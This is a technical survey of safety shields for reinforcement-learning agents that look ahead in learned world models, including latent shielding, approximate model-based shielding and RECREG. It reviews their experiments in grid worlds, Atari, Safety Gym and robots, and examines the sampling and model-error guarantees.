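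Two recent systems carry a run-time safety mechanism from simulation to hardware. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor robot with a separate safety module, which the researchers verified before deployment and did not retrain for the real robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 real-world episodes with this shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8 per cent without it. It completed 61.1 per cent of its tasks either way. The sample is small, and a robot with a true collision rate of 15 per cent would get through 18 episodes without a collision about one time in twenty. The guarantee also holds only while the safety sensors are properly calibrated.

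*SafeLoop* (2026) concerns a pair of robot arms that fold cloth, stack cups and put a toy in a drawer. One component estimates risk from camera images, and another, trained in simulation, uses the estimate to decide when to move the arms back to an earlier safe position and let the policy try again. The second component worked on the real arms without further training, but the risk estimator needed additional training on labelled real-world images. Hazards fell by about 78 per cent on average over 25 attempts at each task. An emulator can restore the entire game, but moving the arms back does not stand a knocked-over cup up again.

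## Can a shield look ahead in a model the agent has learned?

Some reinforcement-learning agents already learn a model of their environment so that they can practise in it and need fewer attempts at the real task. He et al. use such a model in place of the emulator. Their method, latent shielding, tries out moves in the model before the agent makes them, so it needs neither a hand-written abstraction nor a simulator. Someone only has to supply a labelling function that reports, at every real time step, whether a violation has occurred.

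### How a world model predicts

A world model is a neural network trained to predict what follows from the agent's actions. It condenses the situation into an internal vector, called the latent state, and predicts how this vector changes. In one of He and colleagues' test environments, a grid world, an image has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while the latent state has only 230.

Their world model comes from Dreamer, an agent that trains its task policy on simulated experience. The latent state has two parts: a memory h, which summarises the past, and a vector z, which describes the present and which the model draws from a probability distribution. Each time step involves four calculations:

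- A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous latent state and action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The encoder combines the memory with the new observation oₜ and produces a distribution for zₜ, written q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ).
- The transition predictor produces its own distribution for zₜ from the memory alone, written p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
- Smaller networks called heads turn the latent state into predictions of the observation and the reward.

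Part of the training loss measures how far the transition predictor's distribution is from the encoder's, so training brings the two closer. The model can then run without observations. It draws ẑ from the transition predictor, updates the memory with the next action, and repeats. Researchers call the result an imagined future. Since each ẑ is a random draw, the same actions can lead to different futures, which lets the model represent wind or a slippery floor.

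When the agent sees only part of the state, the memory can combine information from several images. The agent always has its own latent state, so the imagined environment is an ordinary MDP even if the real one is not fully observable.

He and colleagues add a head that predicts from the latent state whether the safety requirement holds. The full training loss is

L = L_observation + L_reward + L_KL + L_violation,

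where L_KL is the difference between the two distributions, and L_violation penalises wrong predictions by the new head. They give the violation class a weight of three in this last term. Because the term is part of the world model's own training, it also pushes the encoder to keep the details that distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

### From imagined futures to a decision

When the task policy proposes an action a, the shield does the following:

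1. It imagines N futures of H steps from the current latent state. Each future begins with a and continues with the task policy's own choices. A little random noise in these choices can widen the range of futures.
2. It counts the futures in which the violation head marks at least one state as unsafe.
3. If their share is at most a threshold ε, it lets a through.
4. Otherwise, it goes through the other actions until it finds one with a safe imagined future.
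5. If it finds none, the agent takes a random action.

With N = 20 and ε = 0.15, the shield accepts an action if at most three of the 20 sampled futures are bad. Because the sample is so small, an action with a true risk of 0.25 would pass this check about 23 per cent of the time, even if the world model were perfect.

Latent shielding (He et al.) examines only what the agent is likely to do. It imagines N × H steps, so the number of steps grows linearly with the horizon, whereas in an exhaustive search it grows exponentially. Bounded prescience shielding accepts an action if at least one continuation is safe, while latent shielding accepts it if the current task policy would probably continue safely.

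The difference matters in the edge example because the imagined futures leave out the shield's own later interventions. If they follow a task policy that falls nine times out of ten at the edge, they give a risk of 0.09 for a, 0.27 for c and 0.45 for b. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield would reject all three and the agent would move at random, even though a would be acceptable if the shield stepped in again at the edge.

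After every violation and every intervention, the agent receives a fixed negative reward instead of the real one. This teaches the task policy to avoid such actions, so the shield should intervene less over time. The training data must also record the action the agent took, not the one it proposed. Otherwise, when the shield replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the world model will learn that the dangerous action had a harmless result. The pseudocode from He and colleagues stores the proposed action, which may be only a notation error.

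A designer can decode the imagined futures back into images to examine why the shield intervened. But the shield no longer comes with a formal guarantee. As He and colleagues say, safety in the real environment depends on how faithfully the world model has captured it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model trained without any data of a robot entering a certain failure region. When the model simulated the robot driving in, the next images showed the robot suddenly in a safe place.

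### Why an untrained shield gets in the way

At the start of training, the world model's predictions are unreliable, so the shield's decisions are too. If the violation head happens to mark every state as unsafe, the shield rejects every action, and the agent moves at random and receives the same negative reward whatever it does.

An error about only part of the environment can last longer. If the head wrongly marks a corridor as dangerous, the shield keeps the agent out, so it never collects the observations that would correct the head. An error that marks a dangerous state as safe tends to last only until the agent enters that state, commits a violation, and receives the correct label from the labelling function.

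He and colleagues therefore use a shield introduction schedule, a rule that determines when the shield is active during training. Their general advice is to leave the shield off until the violation head's loss stops falling quickly. In the grid world, they kept it off for the first 10 episodes, then used it in every third episode, after 20 episodes in every other one, and after 30 in all of them. They also started with a lenient threshold of 0.5 and lowered it steadily to 0.125. (Their list of settings gives 0.15 instead.)

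He and colleagues tested the schedule by training five agents with it and five without it for 100 episodes in a grid world with a fixed layout. Both groups began with about the same reward, but the agents with the schedule then consistently earned more. The researchers compared only reward, and the schedule may well cause some additional violations because it leaves the agent without any protection for the first 10 episodes of 500 steps each. They left a comparison of different schedules to later work.

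### Results in two small environments

He et al. tested latent shielding in two environments. In Visual Grid World, the agent sees an image of the grid and moves to randomly placed targets while avoiding red squares. One version always has the same layout, and the other generates new layouts. In Cliff Driver, a car has 20 steps to get as close as possible to the edge of a cliff without going over. The agent observes its distance and speed. At each step, the controls may stick and repeat the previous action, with probability 0.1 in one version and 0.5 in the other.

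The three baselines were Dreamer without a shield, Dreamer with the simulator-based shield, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which has no world model and limits the expected cost of violations during training. The CPO agents trained for two to five times as long as the others. The table gives averages over five training runs for each method.

| Environment | Measure | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator-based shield | CPO |
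|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | Violations in training | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 | 16,455 |
| | Violations per test episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 | 13.43 |
| | Test reward | 15,067 | 13,148 | 12,468 | −2,925 |
| Grid, generated | Violations in training | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 | 18,705 |
| | Violations per test episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 | 19.60 |
| | Test reward | 8,084 | 6,825 | 1,938 | −1,588 |
| Cliff, sticking 0.1 | Violations in training | 58.2 | 90.0 | 24.0 | 973 |
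| | Violations per test episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.40 |
| | Test reward | 8.57 | 10.76 | 10.50 | 7.56 |
| Cliff, sticking 0.5 | Violations in training | 91.8 | 157.6 | 80.4 | 3,126 |
| | Violations per test episode | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| | Test reward | 8.10 | 6.63 | 7.10 | 6.44 |

In both grid worlds, the latent shield reduced test violations by a factor of 7.5 compared with no shield, and the agent also earned more reward. During training, violations fell by 45 per cent in the fixed grid but by only 8 per cent in the generated grids, where the shielded agent still committed some 14,000. That 8 per cent is a difference of about 1,300 violations, while the standard deviation for the unshielded agents was 4,686, so these runs give little evidence that the shield made training in changing layouts any safer.

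With an exact simulator, the agent never entered a red square, even in training. But it earned much less reward in the generated grids, and He and colleagues noticed that its world model predicted unsafe states poorly, probably because the agent had never been in one.

The Cliff Driver results are harder to interpret. When the controls rarely stuck, no Dreamer agent violated the requirement in the tests, so the latent shield could only have helped during training, and its agents earned the least reward of the three. When the controls stuck half the time, the latent shield averaged slightly fewer test violations than the simulator-based one (0.18 versus 0.22). He and colleagues suggest that their model captures randomness better, and call the result impressive because the simulator-based shield examined 1,024 sequences per step. But the standard deviations were 0.84 and 1.18, so the difference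 could easily be chance. The number of futures the latent shield imagined in this environment is also unclear, because the paper gives 20 in its text and 10 in its list of settings.

Part of the improvement may come from the negative reward for violations and interventions rather than the look-ahead. The researchers list this reward as one of their additions to Dreamer, but they did not test it separately. The environments were also easy to look ahead in. A horizon of two steps was enough for the grid worlds, where the danger is never more than one move away when it matters, and Cliff Driver used a horizon of six.

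### Later shields on better world models

A later version of Dreamer, DreamerV3, can look much further ahead. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses it for a shield that simulates 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps before each action. One of the paper's tests is Seaquest, the Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. At 30 steps each, the futures take 15,360 steps in the latent space. A graphics processor can largely run these in parallel, but training still took about twice as long as without a shield.

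They also differ from He and colleagues in taking only the first action of each imagined future from the task policy. The rest come from a backup policy trained to avoid violations, so the shield checks whether that policy could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action. In the edge example, a well-trained backup policy would bring the estimated risk of action a back down from 0.09 to about 0.02.

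The world model can also learn requirements that depend on the past. One rule for Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. During training, an automaton tracks the rule and reports violations. A single image cannot show how long ago the submarine picked up the diver, so the recurrent memory has to learn to track this itself.

For this rule, the average violation rate over five runs fell from 0.00179 without a shield to 0.00025 with one, and the reward did not fall. A second rule requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board and never to run out of oxygen or be hit. Here the rate fell only from 0.00053 to 0.00044, which is within the variation between runs. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that anyone who plays the game well mostly follows this rule anyway.

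They also tested the shield in three navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments, with images from a front-facing camera:

| Task | Violation rate, no shield | Violation rate, shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.0562 | 0.0050 | 22.2 | 17.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.188 | 0.0213 | 20.6 | 7.88 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.0836 | 0.0037 | 17.4 | 7.56 |

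Violations became 9 to 23 times less frequent, but the agent's reward fell by 22 to 62 per cent. The shield Goodall and Belardinelli published in 2023 performed about as well with the same world model, so the results are stronger evidence for look-ahead in DreamerV3 than for any particular feature of the new method.

*RECREG* proves guarantees for small environments with finitely many states, but they do not apply to these experiments. The proofs require the risks allowed at each step to sum to no more than the total allowed risk. The shield here accepts a risk of 0.01 at every step, and a Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so the allowed risks can sum to 270.

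### What the latent state leaves out

A violation head can use only the information in the latent state. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same vector, even a perfect head will make the same prediction for both, and a cautious shield has to block an action in both situations even if it is unsafe in only one.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares three ways of using safety labels. The first, used by He and colleagues, includes the labels in the world model's own training. The second leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on its latent states. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. In a simulated task where a ball has to get past a block, the researchers allowed all three shields the same rate of missed dangers. The shield with the separate encoder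 refused the fewest safe actions and let the agent reach the most goals. This result comes from a single navigation task, but it suggests that a latent state also used for planning may not be the best basis for a safety check.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from the safety check more strictly. It starts from a world model that predicts latent states without reconstructing images, and leaves that model unchanged. One added network converts the predicted latent states into the vehicle's future positions and headings, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image. The shield then checks geometrically whether the vehicle would enter those areas, with a margin for prediction errors, and keeps a stopping manoeuvre ready.

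In 288 simulated parking attempts, the shielded vehicle had no violations. Without the shield, a tractor with a trailer collided, left the permitted area or jackknifed in 34.4 per cent of its 96 attempts. The shield raised its success rate from 60.4 to 82.3 per cent. The vehicle was controlled by a planner, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The training data must include the vehicle's true positions and maps of the unsafe areas, which a simulator supplied, so the method needs more outside information than a label for each violation.

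Changing the encoder does not help if the sensors miss information needed to tell whether an action is safe. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a real robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The world model predicted the next 16 steps, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill. With camera images alone, the estimate was below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that then spilled rice. The model could recognise a spill once rice was on the plate, but the earlier images did not show whether the bottle was full. With a touch sensor on the gripper as well, the estimate was below 0.2 for only one of the movements that then spilled rice.

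The researchers then adjusted each shield's threshold so that it would let through about 12 per cent of the movements that cause a spill. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each shield allowed a spill in 14 per cent. The camera-only shield did this by blocking most movements, including safe ones. With an empty bottle, which could not spill, it blocked the movement in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 40 per cent for the shield with the touch sensor.

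## How can a learned shield detect danger beyond its horizon?

By the time the acid at the end of the conveyor belt comes within the shield's horizon, the robot can no longer get off. A shield with a world model could predict further ahead, but each predicted step starts from the previous one, so errors build up. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore stop each prediction after 15 steps and use a learned function to estimate how dangerous the last predicted state is. Their method, approximate model-based shielding, needs an outside source to label every real time step, as latent shielding does.

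### A price for every cell of the belt

Latent shielding classifies imagined states as safe or unsafe. Approximate model-based shielding uses a cost predictor, a head of the world model trained to output 0 for a state that meets the requirement and a fixed cost C for a violation. The experiments with the newer version of the method set C to 10. Predictions can fall anywhere in between, so the model can spread its uncertainty over several steps. If a laser might hit the player at either the sixth or the seventh step, the model can predict a cost of 5 for each, whereas a yes-or-no classifier might mark neither as unsafe.

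A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the expected future cost of violations from a state. Here it assumes that the task policy goes on choosing the actions. The critic learns from imagined futures, and its basic rule is

value of a state = its own cost + γ × value of the next state.

With the discount factor used in the later experiments, γ = 0.997, the acid has the value 10, the last cell of the belt 9.97, the cell before it 9.94, and a cell eight steps from the acid 9.76. During training, these values spread backwards from the acid until they reach the start of the belt. From then on, an imagined future that stops anywhere on the belt has a final state with a value close to 10, although the acid never appears in it. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same example to argue that a robot with a critic can avoid the belt without a longer horizon. The robot will probably have to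 fall into the acid first, though, because otherwise the world model has no data on where the belt leads.

### Keeping the critic from exaggerating

An exaggerated value makes the shield block harmless actions, and this can happen in two ways.

First, the discounted costs of distant violations can add up to more than C, the cost of a single immediate violation. For example, violations 100 and 101 steps ahead have discounted costs of 7.40 and 7.38, which together exceed C. The method prevents this with a safety discount, which equals γ in safe states and 0 in violating ones. A violation then counts as the end of the episode, so the critic's value excludes any later costs and should never exceed C. Another head of the world model learns to predict this discount.

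Second, the critic learns partly from its own estimates, so an overestimate for one state can raise the estimates for earlier states. Goodall and Belardinelli borrow a remedy from TD3, an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning. They train two critics and use the lower of the two values, both as the training target and in the shield's decisions. The targets come from slowly updated copies of the critics. Taking the lower value reduces needless interventions, but when the critics' estimates of a real danger differ, the shield uses the more optimistic one.

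### Testing one imagined future

For each imagined future, the shield adds the predicted costs of the first 14 steps to the critics' value for the 15th state:

cost = ĉ₁ + γĉ₂ + … + γ¹³ĉ₁₄ + min(v₁, v₂),

where ĉ is the predicted cost at a step and v₁ and v₂ are the two critics' values. The future counts as safe if this total is below γ^(T−1)·C. T is the shield horizon, the number of steps over which the shield is meant to rule out a violation, and the experiments set it to 30. The limit is therefore 0.997²⁹ × 10, or about 9.17. A certain violation at step 30 costs exactly that much, so the future fails the test. At step 31 the cost would be 9.14, and the future would pass.

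In practice, the boundary at step 30 is imprecise because costs shrink slowly with time. A 5 per cent overestimate of the critics' value moves the boundary by about 16 steps. The published formula also adds the critics' value without discounting it for the steps already imagined. Applied as written, it moves the boundary to around step 45.

The critics' value is also an average, so the shield can miss harm that is likely but not certain. Suppose a state leads to a violation almost at once with probability 0.8, and otherwise never. Its value is about 8, which is below the limit, so every imagined future that ends in this state would count as safe, and the shield could accept an action with an 80 per cent risk. Goodall and Belardinelli say that accurate critics allow the shield to check bounded safety over the longer horizon, but this holds only where the outcome beyond step 15 is close to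 certain, as it is on the belt.

### When the backup policy takes over

Before each real action, the shield imagines 512 futures in which, as in latent shielding, the task policy makes all the choices. It accepts the action if the share of safe futures is at least

1 − Δ + ε = 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99,

where Δ is the permitted risk and ε is a margin for estimation error. At most five of the 512 futures may fail the test. The shield is thus much stricter than a permitted risk of 10 per cent suggests. Subtracting the margin instead would lower the required share to 0.81. Goodall and Belardinelli note that their choice can make the agent too cautious and the other too permissive, and they prefer caution.

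If too few futures pass, a backup policy chooses the action. This policy learns in the world model, alongside the task policy. It minimises expected cost and ignores reward. Its training uses the ordinary discount rather than the safety discount, so avoiding a second violation after a first still lowers its expected cost. Designers who already have a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking in a car, can use that instead.

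This shield does not test whether the backup policy can keep the agent safe, as the shield in *RECREG* does, so an intervention helps only if the backup policy has already learned to avoid the danger. Early in training, the backup policy, the critics and the world model are all unreliable, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees then.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent acts in the real environment under the shield and stores what happens. In the second, the world model learns from the stored data, and both policies and the critics are trained on futures simulated by the model, where violations do no harm. Unlike latent shielding, the method needs no schedule for introducing the shield and gives no negative reward when the shield intervenes.

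### Results in Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli first tried the method with DreamerV2, an older version of the world model, in two games. In Assault, the shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers called the results "far from complete".

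They then moved to DreamerV3 and tested five games, with the same settings in all of them. The requirements were:

- Assault: no laser hits and no overheating
- Double Dunk, a basketball game: no stepping out of bounds and no shooting before clearing the ball
- Enduro, a car race: no crashes
- Kung-Fu Master: no loss of energy or of a life
- Seaquest: no surfacing without a diver, no hits and no running out of oxygen

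One comparison agent had the same world model but no shield. It used a Lagrangian penalty, a standard safety-constraint method that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the expected cost exceeds a set limit. The other two, IQN and Rainbow, had neither a world model nor a safety mechanism. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with a 25 per cent chance of a sticky action at each step. The table gives each agent's total violations during training and best single-episode score.

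| Game | Measure | DreamerV3 | With shield | With Lagrangian penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Violations | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| | Best score | 14,738 | 44,467 | 19,832 | 9,959 | 9,632 |
| Double Dunk | Violations | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 188,363 | – |
| | Best score | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |
| Enduro | Violations | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
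| | Best score | 2,369 | 2,367 | 2,365 | 2,375 | 2,383 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Violations | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| | Best score | 97,000 | 117,200 | 97,200 | 51,600 | 59,500 |
| Seaquest | Violations | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 53,516 | 67,101 |
| | Best score | 4,860 | 145,550 | 1,940 | 34,150 | 1,900 |

Rainbow has no figures for Double Dunk because it failed to learn the game.

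The shield reduced violations in all five games, by 97 per cent in Kung-Fu Master, 92 per cent in Double Dunk, 45 per cent in Seaquest, 33 per cent in Assault and 21 per cent in Enduro. In Enduro, both agents without a world model had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to this game, but they have no firm explanation.

Even in Kung-Fu Master, the shielded agent committed nearly 11,000 violations, about one every 900 steps, and in Enduro it committed one every 76 steps. Such rates are tolerable in Atari games, but it would be unacceptable for a robot to collide with something every few hundred steps.

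Scores were no lower with the shield, and the best score in Seaquest was 30 times as high. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the games, where avoiding violations and collecting points usually go together. A best score is also an unreliable measure, since one lucky episode can determine it.

Each agent trained only once on each game, so the table cannot separate the shield's effect from ordinary variation between runs. The large reduction in Kung-Fu Master is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller ones could be. When Goodall and Belardinelli tested the successor method, *RECREG*, on the same Seaquest requirement over five runs, the reduction was within the variation between runs.

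The Lagrangian agent was a weak baseline. Its violations rose in Enduro and Kung-Fu Master, and Goodall and Belardinelli say the method may need more careful tuning. They had taken its settings from a different benchmark, Safety Gym. They also set a loose limit of about 9 on its expected discounted cost, when a single immediate violation adds 10. If violations are evenly spread, this limit permits one about every 370 steps, or some 27,000 over a training run. In Assault, even the unshielded agent stayed below that number, so the penalty gave the Lagrangian agent little incentive to reduce violations.

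### How overrides can hold back learning

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applies the method to the robot navigation tasks of Safety Gym. The fastest route there often leads through a hazard, so an agent has to give up some reward to be safe. The paper points out that the Atari work had implicitly assumed that the policy with the highest reward is also safe.

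With the original shield, the agent's rewards varied widely between episodes. The researchers think the likely cause is a conflict between the two policies. The task policy steers through the hazard towards the goal, and at the hazard's edge the shield hands control to the backup policy, which brakes. The task policy then steers the same way again, and the two "continuously fight for control" while the robot makes no progress. A route round the hazard would be safe and still reach the goal, but the backup policy ignores the goal and the task policy does not account for the direct route being blocked, so neither steers the robot that way.

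The task policy cannot easily learn that the shield will intervene, because it trains on imagined futures without a shield. In those futures, the robot drives through the hazard and collects the full reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that an agent's critic learn from the action the agent executed and not only from the unsafe one it proposed. This keeps the training data correct, as in latent shielding, but does not remove the conflict between the task policy and the shield. An accurate world model still predicts that driving on would lead to the goal, so the task policy has no reason to take another route.

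Latent shielding gives the agent a negative reward for each intervention, to discourage it from proposing actions that trigger an intervention. Approximate model-based shielding dropped this penalty, but for Safety Gym the researchers put safety information back into the task policy's training.

### Three ways to penalise danger

The task policy learns by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely in the same situation if the rewards that followed it were high, and less likely if they were low. G is the discounted sum of later rewards, and G_C is the discounted sum of later costs. The original method adjusts the policy using G alone. The 2024 paper tests three replacements.

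The simple penalty uses G − αG_C, where α is the weight on the future costs G_C. An additional critic estimates these costs, and α was 1 in the experiments. The penalty gives the task policy an incentive to avoid the hazard without relying on the shield.

Probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), which the researchers adapted from earlier work, also scales down rewards that follow a dangerous action. It multiplies G by the ratio

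(probability that the backup policy stays safe after this action) / (probability that it stays safe from this state),

and then subtracts a penalty as before. In the edge example from the first section, a good backup policy would choose a and stay safe with probability 0.98. After b, this probability is only 0.90, so a reward that follows b counts for 0.90 / 0.98, or 92 per cent of its value. A reward that follows a certain fall counts for nothing. The implementation estimates the ratio from the backup policy's critic.

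Counter-example guided policy optimisation (COPT) evaluates whole imagined futures instead of single actions. In model checking, a counter-example is a run that breaks the requirement. The more an imagined future violates the requirement, the less COPT counts its rewards, and it again applies the penalty as well. With the published settings, rewards keep about 70 per cent of their weight in a future without violations, about half in one with a single immediate violation, and about 2 per cent in one where the robot spends the first five steps in a hazard.

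### Results in Safety Gym

The agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image and controls its movement with two numbers between −1 and 1. In PointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a series of goals and must stay out of marked areas. PointGoal2 is larger and adds vases that the robot must not hit. CarGoal1 has the same rule as PointGoal1 but uses a car with two separately driven wheels, which is harder to control.

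The comparison agent again uses DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty and no shield. The reported figures are averages over five training runs with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task and training length | Measure | Shield, simple penalty | Shield, PLPG | Shield, COPT | Lagrangian, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | Violations | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 13,937 ± 1,722 | 10,766 ± 2,877 | 24,996 ± 6,627 |
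| | Reward | 17.3 ± 3.3 | 17.8 ± 2.2 | 18.2 ± 1.7 | 19.2 ± 0.9 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million | Violations | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 30,673 ± 1,800 | 30,839 ± 4,647 | 52,157 ± 6,151 |
| | Reward | 10.6 ± 2.6 | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 9.2 ± 4.1 | 15.8 ± 1.8 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million | Violations | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 13,236 ± 3,294 | 14,500 ± 4,675 | 28,639 ± 4,644 |
| | Reward | 8.9 ± 3.0 | 5.9 ± 2.3 | 6.0 ± 4.2 | 11.2 ± 4.1 |
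| PointGoal1, 10 million | Violations | 19,039 ± 2,339 | 17,049 ± 1,321 | 18,320 ± 3,080 | 46,153 ± 4,637 |
| | Reward | 16.6 ± 2.2 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 19.7 ± 1.4 |

The shielded agents had between 41 and 63 per cent fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent. This is much firmer evidence than the Atari table, because each agent had five runs and the intervals do not overlap. The shielded agents also learned more slowly. In PointGoal1 they came close to the Lagrangian agent's reward, but in PointGoal2 their reward was lower by about a third or more and was still rising when training ended.

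If the long PointGoal1 runs began like the short ones, the PLPG agent committed about 14,000 of its 17,000 violations in the first tenth of training, when the shield's components had been trained on the least data.

The three penalties performed similarly in the short runs. The researchers report that in the long runs the agent with the simple penalty seemed to diverge, while PLPG and COPT remained stable. The simple-penalty agent's final reward was the lowest of the four, but its confidence interval overlaps with the other three. The researchers say that the convergence of PLPG and COPT needs more study.

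It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the shield, because the shielded agents differ from the Lagrangian agent in how they penalise violations as well as in having a shield. The Lagrangian agent's limit in these tasks works out at roughly three violations per 1,000 steps. It averaged about 2.4 per 1,000 frames during the last nine million frames of the long runs, so it probably stayed within its limit. A stricter limit might have narrowed the gap but lowered the agent's reward.

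The same two researchers ran the Atari and Safety Gym tests and the later comparison in *RECREG*, where approximate model-based shielding did about as well in Safety Gym as its successor.

### Other ways to judge the last state

The critics' value is hard to interpret because it combines the probability of a violation with its delay. A value of 5 can mean an even chance of an immediate violation or a certain violation about 230 steps away. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli train the backup policy with "eventual discounting", which gives a violation the same cost no matter when it happens. If that cost is 1, the expected cost is the probability that the agent will ever violate the requirement, which a designer can compare directly with a permitted risk. This probability is less useful where every step carries some risk, because over unlimited time it approaches 1 in every state.

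Another approach requires that the agent can return to a region already known to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) starts from a control invariant set, a set of states that the backup policy can keep the system in indefinitely. A state outside this set counts as recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system back within N steps. In the paper's example of a cart balancing a pole, two starting states are both within the permitted limits, but the backup policy returns the cart to the set from only one of them. From the other, the cart leaves the limits.

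If a shield has a set of states from which the agent stays safe for as long as a backup policy is in control, it does not have to estimate what happens beyond its horizon when a future ends inside that set. But someone must first establish the set. Checking for recoverability is also slow, and takes up most of the training time when the shield does it at every step.

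## How far can look-ahead in a learned model be trusted?

A shield that estimates risk by simulating futures in a learned world model can go wrong in two ways. The simulated futures are a random sample, so by chance they may include too few unsafe ones. This sampling error shrinks as the shield simulates more futures. The world model can also make wrong predictions, and simulating more futures doesn't reduce this model error because they all come from the same model.

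The model discussed earlier puts the risk of action c in the edge example at 0.04, when it is really 0.06. With 20 imagined futures, the shield's estimate might be 0, 0.05 or 0.10. With a million futures, it would be almost exactly 0.04, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would accept c every time.

### Sampling error

Approximate model-based shielding accepts an action if a large enough share of its imagined futures is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error in this share. The inequality applies to any series of independent yes-or-no results, here whether each future is safe. Let μ be the true probability of staying safe for n steps, and μ̃ the share of safe futures in a sample of m. Then

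P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for m gives their first theorem. If the shield samples from the true dynamics, its estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ).

Researchers call such a statement a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The required number of futures does not depend on how many states the environment has, but halving ε quadruples it.

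The published settings are 512 futures, ε = 0.09, a permitted risk of 0.1 and a horizon of 30 steps. With a perfect model, the estimated probability of staying safe would be off by 0.09 or more in at most 0.05 per cent of checks. An action passes only if at least 507 of the 512 futures are safe, so if the estimate is within ε of the true probability, that probability is at least 0.9 for an accepted action.

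Hoeffding's inequality is often far too pessimistic because it has to hold for every possible μ. Exact binomial probabilities can be used instead to calculate how the rule would behave if the model were perfect and the shield classified every future correctly. An action with a 10 per cent risk would almost never pass, and one with a 2 per cent risk would pass about 6 per cent of the time. Even an action with a 1 per cent risk would be rejected about 40 per cent of the time. For a limit of 10 per cent, 512 futures are therefore more than enough, and sampling error is not the main concern.

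### Adding model error

In their first paper on the method, Goodall and Belardinelli proved only the result for the true dynamics and left the learned model to future work. In their next paper, they added a second theorem, which measures model error by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. If the true chance of reaching the edge is 0.3 and the model's is 0.2, the distance is 0.1.

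The theorem fixes the task policy and compares the true distribution of the next state with the model's. If their distance is at most ε/n in every state, the shield's estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

With the published settings, ε/n is 0.09/30 = 0.003. The error of 0.1 in the edge example is more than 30 times too large.

The theorem requires four times as many futures as the first one because half of ε in its proof is set aside for model error, leaving only half for sampling error. With 512 futures, the formula gives δ ≈ 0.25, but the paper lists δ = 0.01, which would take about 1,300 futures. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that they used a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety, but the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality still gives about 0.13. The discrepancy matters little in practice because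 the exact probability of such an overestimate is much smaller.

The proof has a more serious gap in its treatment of model error. It shows that the true and predicted distributions of the state after t steps differ by at most t times the one-step error. It then averages these distributions over all n steps and uses the distance between the two averages as a bound on the error in μ. But μ depends on whole sequences of future states, and these averages do not determine it.

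Suppose every step carries a 0.3 per cent chance of a violation that the model leaves out. The one-step error is then 0.003, which the theorem permits. The model predicts no violations, but the true probability of a violation within 30 steps is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or 8.6 per cent. The proof allows only 4.5 per cent for model error, so this error uses up nearly all of ε and leaves almost none of it for sampling error.

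Halving the permitted one-step error to 0.0015 closes the gap. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* in effect does this in its version of the theorem, although its proof contains the same step. It states the condition in terms of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the information lost when the model's prediction replaces the true distribution. The divergence may be at most ε²/(2n²), or 0.0000045 with the published settings. Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound total variation distance, then limits that distance to at most 0.0015.

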